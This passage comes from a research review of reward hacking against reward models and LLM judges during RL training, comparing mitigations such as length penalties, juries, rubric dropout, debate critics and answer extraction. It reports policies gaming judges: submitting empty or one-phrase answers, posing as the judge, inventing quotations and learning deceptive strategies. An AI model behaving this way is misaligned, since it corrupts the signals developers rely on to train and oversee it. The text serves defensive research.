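Their tests show why a developer should measure a bias before correcting it. An older reward model based on DeBERTa favoured verbose answers, but several newer ones favoured concise answers and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer to a school mathematics problem above a verbose correct one. This is probably because their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length. A fixed length penalty would make the newer models' bias worse. The probe reduced the bias in both directions, while average accuracy on the RewardBench2 benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

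The same method reduced a bias against hedging, which had lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average when a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure". The method did not work for flattery. When removing the direction for agreement with the user reduced agreement with false claims, it also made something else worse, such as by reducing agreement with true claims.

The right strength for a probe also varied between models. When directions associated with stated confidence were removed at full strength, one model's calibration score rose from 0.18 to 0.39, but another's fell from 0.35 to 0.13. At half strength, the second model's score stayed at 0.35.

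### A length penalty during GRPO

Lamparth and colleagues ran the most direct test of a length penalty in online training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, using an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and four responses per prompt. They subtracted λ points per 100 tokens from each response's score, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting with four random seeds.

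| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (free-form answers) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the policy also became more confident and less accurate on factual questions. The chance that it stated higher confidence in a correct answer than in a wrong one also fell, from 0.72 to 0.65. Training without the penalty had none of these effects, so ordinary reinforcement learning cannot explain them.

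This is bias substitution. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty removed hedging, which takes extra words, and that the reward model already favoured confident answers. Fein and colleagues had found that the same reward model preferred direct answers. But Lamparth and colleagues did not measure whether the reward depended more on confidence after training, so their explanation is plausible but unproven.

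Accuracy also fell much more than confidence rose. The size of the fall is uncertain, with a 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 of 0.29 to 0.52. The changes at λ = 4 were in the same direction as at λ = 8 but mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

This experiment had little excess length to remove, because responses grew by only 12 tokens without the penalty and the training code cut them off at 256 tokens. It shows that a penalty can do harm, but not whether the harm would outweigh the benefit if responses had doubled in length.

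Lamparth and colleagues also cite Miao and colleagues (2025), who trained three policies with a length penalty and a different reward model. A GPT-4 judge still rated the policies lower late in training, and the remaining problem was overcautious refusals. The two experiments suggest that a penalty's side effect depends on the policy and reward model, although Miao and colleagues showed the refusals only through examples.

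### Why other features change

Features of a response tend to occur together, so a penalty on one can change others. A simple case from Lamparth and colleagues shows how much. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features that follow a joint normal distribution under the reference model. If a correction lowers the weight on length by g, the KL formula changes the average of any other feature j by

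Δ_j = −g · Cov(length, φ_j) / β

If each feature is measured in standard deviations, g is 0.1 and β is 0.05, length falls by 2 standard deviations. Confidence rises by 0.6 if its correlation with length in the reference model is −0.3, even though the reward's weight on confidence has not changed. Accuracy falls by 0.4 if its correlation with length is +0.2.

In this model, a correction that exactly cancels a judge's length bias produces the same policy as training with an otherwise identical judge that lacks the bias. Confidence rises because the length bias had been holding it down, and a larger penalty raises it further. In the GRPO experiment, training without a penalty left confidence about where it started, so the penalty did more than stop the length bias from lowering confidence.

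A length penalty might also make flattery more common. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for differences between models and prompts. This is only a correlation, and flattery did not clearly increase in the GRPO experiment.

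Substitution is different from failing to fix the targeted feature. To tell them apart, a developer needs to measure the target, other features and true quality in the trained policy's responses:

- If the policy still exploits length, the correction has failed on its target. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments by Park and colleagues (2024), who added a length penalty to DPO. Responses became shorter, but in 11 of 12 settings length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in the reward implied by the trained policy.
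- If length improves but another undeserving feature changes and quality does not rise, the correction has caused substitution.
- If quality falls and no other undeserving feature changes, the correction has overshot or removed something useful.

In the last case, the developer can repeat the test with only part of the correction. If a weaker correction improves quality, the original was too strong. If the correction doesn't help at any strength, the feature probably carried real information about quality. When quality rises but another feature also changes, the correction is still an improvement, though that other feature may cause problems later.

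### Corrections under best-of-N selection

Lamparth and colleagues also tested local calibration and the length probe with best-of-N selection. A small Llama model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and five reward models each picked the best one, with and without the corrections. When responses to all AlpacaEval prompts were pooled, calibration cut the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N selection compares only responses to the same prompt, and within single prompts the results were much worse.

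| Reward model | Original correlation within prompts | After calibration | After probe | Win rate with calibration | Win rate with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
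| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The win rates are adjusted for length and compare the selected responses with those the uncorrected reward model selected. Calibration reversed the length preference of all three Skywork models and strengthened AllenAI's existing preference for short responses.

The correlation between length and score across prompts can differ from the correlation within each prompt because some questions need longer answers. Suppose a judge gives 0.4 to two answers to a simple question, with 100 and 200 tokens, and 0.8 to two answers to a harder one, with 500 and 600 tokens. Length has no effect on the score within either prompt, but a regression of score on length over all four answers has a slope of about 0.09 per 100 tokens. Subtracting this estimated length effect makes the shorter answer to each question score higher. GRPO compares responses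 to the same prompt, so a developer should estimate the length effect within prompts.

The probe weakened the correlation within prompts for all five reward models and slightly improved responses with four of them, but the fifth did clearly worse. On mathematics problems, the probe raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, almost entirely because of DeBERTa, while calibration lowered it to 61.2%. Fein and Lamparth wrote both papers on the probe, so an independent test would be useful.

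These results are compatible with the gains that Huang and colleagues found with DPO. Their two reward models had a strong length bias, while most of those in the best-of-N test had only a weak one within prompts. Calibration may help when the bias is large and do harm when it is small. The best-of-N test measured no features other than length, so it cannot show whether the cases where calibration did harm involved substitution.

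### Updating a correction during training

A developer could re-estimate the length effect as the policy changes. For judge A, whose bonus grows faster as responses get longer, an estimate from responses of about 600 tokens would be 0.12 per 100 tokens, three times the original. For judge B, the estimate would fall to zero once all responses were longer than 300 tokens. Calculation time should not be an obstacle, since Huang and colleagues calibrated 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor. They also found that a few hundred examples were enough.

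None of the experiments above updated a correction during training, so the benefit of doing so is unproven. Updating would address changes in length, but it would not stop the policy from switching to a feature that the developer does not measure. It could also remove deserved credit. If the policy learns to write longer answers because they contain better explanations, the updated correction will subtract part of that improvement as length bias.

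### Score corrections with an LLM judge

Lamparth and colleagues say their theory applies to any reward that gives a single number, including LLM judges and rubric scores. But their experiments used only scalar reward models, so the size of an effect may differ for judges and rubrics. Some LLM judges have little or no preference for longer answers. In Soumik's tests, described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones, so a length penalty would add to its bias.

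Huang and colleagues calibrated the verdicts of a GPT-4 judge and used them to rank language models. The ranking's correlation with one human leaderboard rose from 0.927 to 0.974, but its correlation with a later version of the leaderboard rose only from 0.944 to 0.947. These results suggest that calibration can work on an LLM judge's verdicts, but they provide little evidence about training on those verdicts. A linear probe is harder to apply to an LLM judge, because it requires access to the judge's activations and a suitable place to remove the direction. Fein and colleagues tested probes only on scalar reward models.

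Coarse grades create another problem in GRPO. Suppose a judge gives 7 out of 10 to all eight responses in a group, whose lengths run from 100 to 800 tokens in steps of 100. Normally the policy would learn nothing from this tie. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a penalty of only 0.01 per 100 tokens gives the shortest response an advantage of about +1.5 and the longest about −1.5. Scalar reward models rarely produce exact ties, so experiments with them may understate how strongly a small penalty affects training with an LLM judge.

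### Warnings, self-critique and bias detectors

Changing the judging process avoids the need to estimate the size of the bias. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested two such changes with Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B. The first was a warning that described the bias before the judge compared the answers. The second was self-critique, in which the judge gave a verdict, analysed whether the bias had affected it, and then decided again.

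They also tested the Reasoning-based Bias Detector, a separate model that reads the judge's verdict and explains whether it looks biased. If the verdict looks biased, the judge reconsiders it with the explanation in its prompt, and the process can repeat. Yang, Bao and colleagues (*Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*) trained the detector on 1,670 examples of reasoning about biased verdicts.

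The table averages Yin and colleagues' results over the three judges. Most rows show the share of correct verdicts when the wrong answer had the more appealing feature. For response order, the number is the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers swapped places.

| Bias | Ordinary prompt | Warning | Self-critique | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 88.5% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 94.8% |
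| Positive tone | 83.8% | 86.0% | 87.2% | 86.0% |
| False citations | 67.0% | 82.7% | 77.5% | 73.5% |
| Confident wording | 94.7% | 97.1% | 97.3% | 94.0% |
| Formatting | 94.7% | 94.1% | 97.1% | 92.5% |
| Claims of majority support | 91.3% | 93.9% | 95.5% | 93.5% |
| Response order | 83.7% | 85.3% | 85.9% | 72.9% |

Self-critique improved results for 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. Warnings worked best against false citations. When Claude reviewed its 106 mistakes involving false citations, it often recognised that a citation was fabricated but still called its verdict unbiased. Self-critique corrected 28 of these mistakes, while a warning corrected 62.

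Warnings barely reduced the length bias. Yang and colleagues found the same with an older judge, Llama-3.1-70B, whose accuracy rose only from 56.2% to 57.6% when its prompt told it to avoid the bias. Their detector raised it to 94.0%. With GPT-4o as the judge, the detector raised accuracy from 71.6% to 76.4% when it output only whether the verdict was biased, and to 91.2% when it also output its reasoning.

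These large gains came from an extreme test, in which the correct response was a bare final answer of about 2 tokens and the wrong one averaged 139 tokens. On two outside benchmarks, the same eight-billion-parameter detector improved average accuracy under length bias by 1 or 2 points. A larger version improved it by about 7 and 11 points.

The detector was also less reliable on unfamiliar biases. It was trained on examples involving length, order, tone and majority support, and on the three other biases in the table it lowered accuracy in five of nine cases. A policy that moves to a new exploit could likewise expose the detector to a bias missing from its training examples.

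A judge that overcorrects may also pass these tests. Yin and colleagues added citations only to wrong answers, so a judge that rejected every answer with a citation would get a perfect score. A policy trained with that judge as its reward would learn to leave out genuine citations. Yang and colleagues checked for this problem with a test in which the longer answer was always correct. A detector trained only to label verdicts as biased or unbiased fell to zero accuracy, while the reasoning detector remained accurate.

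Neither study trained a policy on the corrected verdicts, but there is some reason to expect that doing so would help. The warning about false citations roughly halved the judges' errors, from 33% to 17%. A similar reduction stopped the policy from exploiting a keyword in Egashira and colleagues' experiment, although their verifier always accepted correct answers, and an LLM judge might reject some.

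The closest evidence from trained policies is less encouraging. Liu and colleagues trained a policy with a judge that reasoned before scoring, and the policy learned a deceptive strategy. Their gold judge missed this strategy even with instructions that targeted it. The judge used in training had itself been trained to reason, so the result does not show what would happen if a developer simply told an ordinary judge to reason first.

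A warning also has to name the right bias. When Yin and colleagues asked Claude to look for "any systematic bias", its accuracy on the length test rose only from 94.0% to 94.8%. Asking about length bias specifically raised it to 98.6%, and giving Claude definitions of all seven biases raised it to 97.8%. A broad list may therefore work well when the developer does not know which listed bias the policy will exploit, but it helps less against an exploit that nobody has described.

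## References, juries and randomised judging

Warnings and length penalties work only against a bias that somebody has already identified. Methods that don't require this include giving the judge a trusted answer to compare each response with, pooling several judges, changing which criteria count from step to step, and training a critic to generate arguments against each response.

### What a reference answer rules out

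A judge grading a mathematics solution without a reference has to decide whether the reasoning looks right, and confident wording or neat formatting can sway it. If it has a reference, it only has to check that the final answer matches, so in principle a wrong answer gets no reward, however well it is written. References can also help with open-ended tasks. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench when trained on rubrics written with reference answers and 32.0 when trained on rubrics written without them.

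A judge given a reference answer can still fail to compare the response with it correctly. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, read the question, the policy's response and the reference answer, and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The policy learned to write only a short phrase of the kind that introduces a solution, and the judge kept accepting it. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence surged. According to Gupta and Joshi, about 94% of the outputs ended up as the same phrase.

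This exploit was probably easy to find. Many honest solutions open with a phrase like that, so the policy only had to stop early.

Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten responses with no useful content, some blank or nearly blank, on five benchmarks. They also measured how well each judge agreed with humans on ordinary responses, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

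| Judge | Empty responses accepted | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 0.80 |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with humans almost as well as GPT-4o did but accepted more than four times as many empty responses. A developer comparing the two on ordinary accuracy would not have seen this difference.

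Much of the trouble seems to come from showing the judge the question. When the researchers left it out, Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder mathematics. This may be because a judge that sees both the question and the reference solves the problem itself and then grades its own solution. On two sets of more general questions, the rate fell from 51.4% to 4.9% on one but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on the other. A judge also often needs to see the question to grade such answers.

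Having the judge reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably reduce false positives. Averaged over the benchmarks, it lowered the false-positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised that of Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

These judges all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better, as Qwen3.8-27B did in Lyu and colleagues' tests. Gupta and Joshi also describe collapses against another judge with yes-or-no verdicts. Of 10 runs, 5 collapsed, mostly into empty outputs and within about 170 steps. Fine-tuning that judge on the known triggers prevented the collapses, but a new search found other triggers that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

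If a judge rewards similarity to the reference answer rather than equivalence to it, a policy could also learn to copy the usual wording and layout of reference answers without getting the content right.

### What averaging judges removes

A jury averages the scores of several judges. If b_k(y) is the error that judge k makes on response y, the error of a jury of m judges is

(b_1(y) + b_2(y) + … + b_m(y)) / m

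Suppose headings change the scores of three judges by +0.4, +0.1 and −0.2. The jury's average bonus is then 0.1. The individual deviations cancel and the shared preference remains, as with the annotators in Ferrara and colleagues' study. With β = 0.05, a bonus of 0.1 still multiplies the odds of headings by 7.4. The policy can exploit this bonus without information about who is on the jury, because the average is a function of what the policy writes, just like a single judge's score.

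Swapping the order of two responses cancels the order effect, because the effect changes sign between the two calls. A preference for headings may not cancel across a jury, because the jury may not include a judge who dislikes headings exactly as much as another likes them.

### How many independent votes a jury has

Suppose each judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of the jury's average error is then

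(σ²/m) · (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Independent judges would give σ²/m. The jury is therefore only as steady as this many independent judges:

m_eff = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If nine judges are worth two independent ones, 1 + 8ρ must equal 4.5, so ρ is about 0.44. At that value, m_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.3, however many judges the developer adds.

The claim that nine judges are worth two comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). In most of the study, nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli had labels from 100 people for each pair of sentences and counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with their majority. Over 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391 across the 36 possible pairs of models, which the formula converts to 2.18 votes.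 Two related datasets gave 2.35 and 2.48 votes. When the same models chose between two responses on RewardBench, which is closer to what a training judge does, the correlation was 0.440 and the result was 1.99 votes.

Rounding the figure to two is fair, and a second method that does not assume equal correlations gave nearly the same result. But the figure measures how much the average error varies, and does not mean that any two of the judges could replace the other seven. Kohli also estimated that ten human annotators would be worth only four to six independent votes on the sentence tasks, so some dependence is normal.

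For training, it helps to rewrite the variance as a shared part and an individual part:

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/m

With nine judges and ρ = 0.44, the shared part of the error variance is 0.44σ² and the individual part is 0.06σ². Adding judges shrinks only the individual part, which is already small. Some of the shared errors may be tied to difficult prompts, and the policy cannot exploit those. Others may come from features the policy can reproduce, and optimisation will search for these. The correlation on a fixed set of items doesn't show how much of the shared error is of each kind.

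Stronger judges may share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several juries on the same 400 pairs from RewardBench:

| Jury | Average correlation | Effective votes | Average judge's accuracy | Majority's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 0.20 | 2.77 | 66% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 92% | 93.3% |
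| Six frontier models, including those three | 0.44 | 1.88 | 89% | 90.0% |
| The six frontier and five open models | 0.19 | 3.83 | 78% | 91.5% |

The three frontier judges come from different companies, but together they were equivalent to less than one and a half independent votes. Mixing strong and weak judges gave the most independent votes, because a frontier model's errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with a small model's. But the mixed jury was slightly less accurate on these pairs than the three frontier judges alone. On a set of safety questions, the mixed jury was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0% for the three frontier judges.

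Choosing judges from different model families does little to make their errors independent. In Kohli's panel, the correlation between judges' errors was only 0.05 higher within families than across them, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different families. A panel with one judge per family was equivalent to 1.93 independent votes. More sophisticated vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve, and the best single judge beat the panel on three of the four datasets. A jury can still be a sensible choice, because a developer without trusted labels would not know which judge was best.

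A low average correlation between judges can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues show that when a smaller group of judges shares a weakness, this average can fall even as majority verdicts get worse. A policy that finds such a weakness could exploit a jury that looks diverse.

Researchers tried the same idea with scalar reward models in 2023 and 2024. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites Coste and colleagues, who reported that ensembles of reward models help against over-optimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues, who concluded that they reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Ramé and colleagues averaged the models' weights instead. The later measurements of correlated errors suggest why an ensemble of LLM judges would also fall short, but there is little direct evidence. Gupta and Joshi list judge aggregation as untested in reinforcement learning.

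### Self-preference

Self-preference is partly under the policy's control, because the policy can drift towards the style that the judge's model family favours, even though it cannot choose its judge.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured self-preference where a program could check every criterion. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failed outputs by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, so an unbiased judge would score 1. When the criteria were unit tests for code, GPT-5 scored 20 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.8. A strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot, but when the researchers grouped the problems by how hard they were to judge, GPT-5 still scored between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups. The bias was much weaker on simple instructions such as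 avoiding commas, where only two of twelve judges clearly favoured themselves.

If a judge's bias comes from being told who wrote a response, the training code can leave that information out, but if it comes from the text itself, the policy can learn to write text the judge favours.

There is evidence that judges respond both to authorship labels and to cues in the text itself. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that judges changed their scores for identical text when told that a different author had produced it. It concludes that familiarity with the text was not a substantial driver in its tests. But labels cannot explain the results of *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), in which eight judges ranked eight answers to medical questions with authorship hidden. Judges placed their own family's answers 1.27 positions closer to first than judges from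 other families placed the same answers. The text must have carried some cue, although the study could not tell whether this was a style common to the family or something specific to each model. Pombal and colleagues link self-preference more to the judge's ability to recognise its own outputs and to the length of those outputs than to how predictable the text is to the judge. Part of self-preference may therefore be length bias.

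The size of the effect also varies. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly lenient towards their own families, after accounting for how strict each judge was. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family preference in three other models after controlling for question difficulty and answer quality. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that without such adjustments, better answers can look like favouritism.

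A jury should reduce self-preference more than shared biases, because judges from different families favour different styles. Suppose one judge adds 0.2 for its own family's style and four judges from other families are neutral. Averaging their scores reduces the bonus to 0.04. With β = 0.05, that bonus multiplies the odds of the style by 2.2, compared with 55 for the biased judge alone. When Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five judges from different families, self-preference fell but did not disappear. Including accurate judges mattered more than including many families.

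A judge from the policy's own family is not necessarily worse for training. The policy gains from the judge's favoured style only when some responses in a group have more of it than others, which may happen more often when the policy starts from a model in another family. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, but none of these studies trained a policy to test this.

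### Changing the rubric during training

Rubric Dropout (Yang et al., August 2026) calculates the reward at each training step after removing a random share of each rubric's criteria, always keeping at least three. The judge still grades the full rubric in one call, so the method adds no judge calls.

All responses to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric at a given step. Otherwise, one response could outscore another merely because the code had dropped the criteria that the first response failed.

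The researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gold judge, graded the policy's answers to questions from other benchmarks. The results below are for the eight-billion-parameter model. "Wrongly credited" means that the training judge accepted a criterion that the gold judge rejected.

| Rubrics and dropout rate | Best gold score | Average gold score, steps 400–600 | Criteria wrongly credited |
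|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, none | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% |
| Medical, about 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9% |
| Medical, about 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2% |
| Science, none | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| Science, about 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8% |
| Science, about 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5% |

Dropout had little effect on the best score a policy reached and helped mostly afterwards, when all the policies got worse. On science, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The difference lasted when the researchers extended training to two passes through the data. They ran each setting only once, so the gains of one or two points on medical questions are weak evidence. The smallest model gained nothing on those questions from 50% dropout.

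The method's mathematics suggests that it slows exploitation without removing the incentive. Suppose two responses are 4 points of rubric weight ahead of the group's average. One leads on a single criterion worth 4 points, the other on four criteria worth 1 point each. If the code drops each criterion with probability 0.5, both responses lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation of the lead is 2 points for the first response and 1 point for the second. A shortcut that satisfies a single criterion therefore becomes a less steady source of reward, but it still increases the average reward.

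Yang and colleagues prove that, in general, dropout only rescales the expected advantage before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. They offer the extra noise as an intuition for why the method works, not as an established mechanism. If the intuition is right, dropout should reduce the decline without preventing it, which is what they found. Dropout should also do little about a judge that rewards a confident tone on every criterion, because the remaining criteria carry the same bias.

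Picking one judge at random from a jury for each group would also leave in place any preferences the judges share. Each update would be noisier than with the full jury but would require fewer calls.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria state the same requirement, dropping each with probability 0.5 removes all three only one time in eight. Block Dropout, a variant in the same paper, groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together. It raised the gold score further in both subjects and at all three model sizes. But on medical rubrics, removing 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower score than removing none, perhaps because too little of the rubric was left. A different method, which gives more weight to the criteria on which responses differ most, did worse still, with a gold score of 27.0.

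### Training a critic alongside the policy

In debate training, the judge reads an argument against the response before it decides. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics at Google DeepMind. The model acted as solver, writing a solution, and as critic, writing a short critique of that solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then read both and decided eight times whether the final answer was correct. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the answer key only to measure accuracy, not for judging or training.

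The comparison run had no critic, and its reward was also the average of eight verdicts. The policy still exploited the judge, because averaging repeated calls to one judge reduces its random variation but not its biases. The policy learned to insert commentary in which it posed as the judge or a critic, and its reward kept rising while accuracy fell. This commentary appeared in about 90% of responses by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%.

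With the critic, the judge's accuracy held roughly steady for much longer, and the solver did not learn to impersonate anyone. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the answer key, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The solver's accuracy then stayed near its peak, which is the more useful result because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

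A jury applies the same average bias to a response at every step, whereas a critic in a debate reads the particular response and gets more reward if the judge rejects it. Training therefore encourages the critic to point out unsupported claims that the judge would otherwise accept, and the critic keeps learning as the solver changes. In preliminary tests, critics that did not train with the solver gave results similar to or worse than having no critic. Showing the judge two solutions at once without a critique did not help either, and policies learned to exploit that setup even faster.

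But the critic is also a policy and can exploit the same judge. When the researchers didn't limit the length of its critiques, it wrote long ones and won almost every time. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed, in a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A limit of up to 150 words prevented the collapse, though it may also keep a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Even with the limit, critics used bold type and capitals and insisted that solutions had catastrophic flaws.

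The judge's strength also mattered. When Kenton and colleagues prevented the judge from reasoning at length, critics invented quotations from the solutions, and the judge often failed to catch them. Letting the solver reply to the critique made up for much of this weakness, and accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate with the stronger judge.

A dishonest critic does limited harm because the developer deploys only the model's first answer and discards the rest of the debate. False critiques are still harmful if they cause correct solutions to lose reward. Training is also slower, since half of each batch goes to the critic and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter. They have tested the method only on mathematics, where a critic can point to a definite error. In essays or advice, the critic may find fewer definite errors to point to, and the judge could find it harder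 to dismiss persuasive but empty critiques.

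## Removing a feature before the judge sees it

Penalties, warnings, juries and critics all leave the judge reading the response as the policy wrote it. The training code can also edit the response first, so that the judge reads T(y) instead of y, where T is the edit. Suppose y₁ and y₂ differ only in formatting and the edit turns both into the same text. Then

T(y₁) = T(y₂), so J(x, T(y₁)) = J(x, T(y₂))

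If formatting is removed before judging, two responses that differ only in formatting have the same expected score, however strongly the judge favours formatting. The judge is still biased, but the policy can no longer trigger the bias. Unlike a penalty, this method doesn't require an estimate of the bias's size.

If an edit removes only part of a feature, the policy can still exploit the judge's bias. Suppose the judge adds 0.2 for a bulleted list, 10% of the reference model's responses contain one, and β is 0.05. If all responses are otherwise equally good, the KL formula puts lists in 86% of the optimised policy's responses. If the edit deletes the bullets but keeps the short lines, and those lines still earn 0.1, lists appear in 45% of responses. The share stays at 10% only if the edit makes the list and prose versions identical. Partial removal may help even less in GRPO, where a small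 bonus can produce almost the same advantage as a large one.

How much the policy can still gain from lists also depends on which ones the edit misses. If it misses one in twenty at random, the average bonus falls from 0.2 to 0.01. But if it misses only lists written in HTML, those keep the full bonus, and the policy can learn to write its lists in HTML.

### One response, five edits

Suppose the policy answers "Why is the sky blue?" with these 40 words:

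```
Great question! Here is everything you need to know:

The sky is blue because sunlight contains every colour and air molecules scatter blue light far more than red, so blue light reaches us from all directions.

Final answer: Rayleigh scattering
```

| Edit | What the judge receives | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Strip Markdown | The same words without asterisks or hyphens | The cheerful opening, the title, the label "The result:" and the short lines |
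| Extract the final answer | "Rayleigh scattering" | Anything the policy writes after "Final answer:" |
| Cut to whole sentences within 25 words | The opening, the title and the sentence about sunlight | Formatting, tone, and length up to the limit |
| Match length | All 40 words, next to a rival of 31 to 60 words | Formatting, tone, and differences in length within that range |
| Rewrite in a uniform style | "The sky is blue because air molecules scatter blue light more than red (Rayleigh scattering)." | The choice of facts |

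The cut removes the explanation because the opening and title use up 14 of the 25 words. Training this way would reward a policy for putting the main point first. The rewrite removes the padding but also improves the answer by explaining Rayleigh scattering, which the original only names.

### Stripping Markdown

Static tests suggest that stripping formatting could remove a large bias. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues had judges compare responses containing a pattern, such as bold type or a list, with copies that had the pattern removed. With ties counted as half a win, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold type 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 75.75% of the time. Stripping both versions before judging would have made them identical.

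Changing the judge's prompt reduces the bias less than removing the feature does. When Soumik made judges reason step by step, Claude Sonnet 4's preference for Markdown fell only from 0.68 to 0.49, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. Soumik recommends that evaluators normalise formatting before judging or tell the judge to ignore it. But nobody appears to have published results from training a policy on verdicts about text stripped of formatting, or from using such verdicts for best-of-N selection.

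A reward model can favor a pattern that was absent from its training data, so removing the pattern from that data does not replace removing it from the input. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues trained a reward model on data without bold type or lists, and it still preferred bold 57.5% of the time.

Stripping Markdown also leaves the wording unchanged, and wording can sway the judge too. GPT-4 Turbo preferred responses with an affirmative phrase 88.75% of the time. The policy could therefore switch from exploiting formatting to exploiting tone, much as other patterns replaced the one that Lyu and colleagues blocked with a rule.

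### Extracting the final answer

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) describes the usual procedure for tasks with a known answer. The code splits each response into a reasoning trace and a final answer, and a verifier compares only the answer with the reference, so the length, tone and layout of the reasoning do not directly affect the reward. If the answer can only be A, B, C or D, the policy can do little to influence the verifier beyond choosing a letter, but a free-text answer gives it more room to do so.

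Extracting the answer before judging it is the only kind of preprocessing covered here that has been clearly tested in training. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems. A rule-based program checked each extracted answer, and a small language model rechecked those the program rejected. With an off-the-shelf model as the second checker, the trained model averaged 57.3% accuracy across benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when trained with rules alone.

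When the checker was a version of that model fine-tuned for verification, the training reward rose and diverged from GPT-4o's verdicts after about 450 steps. The policy had learned to submit a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long string of gibberish. Accuracy eventually collapsed, even though the checker never saw the policy's reasoning.

Another fine-tuned verifier, xVerify-3B-Ia, did not have this problem. It gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout the run. Extraction therefore reduced what the policy could exploit, but the outcome still depended on how the verifier handled the remaining text.

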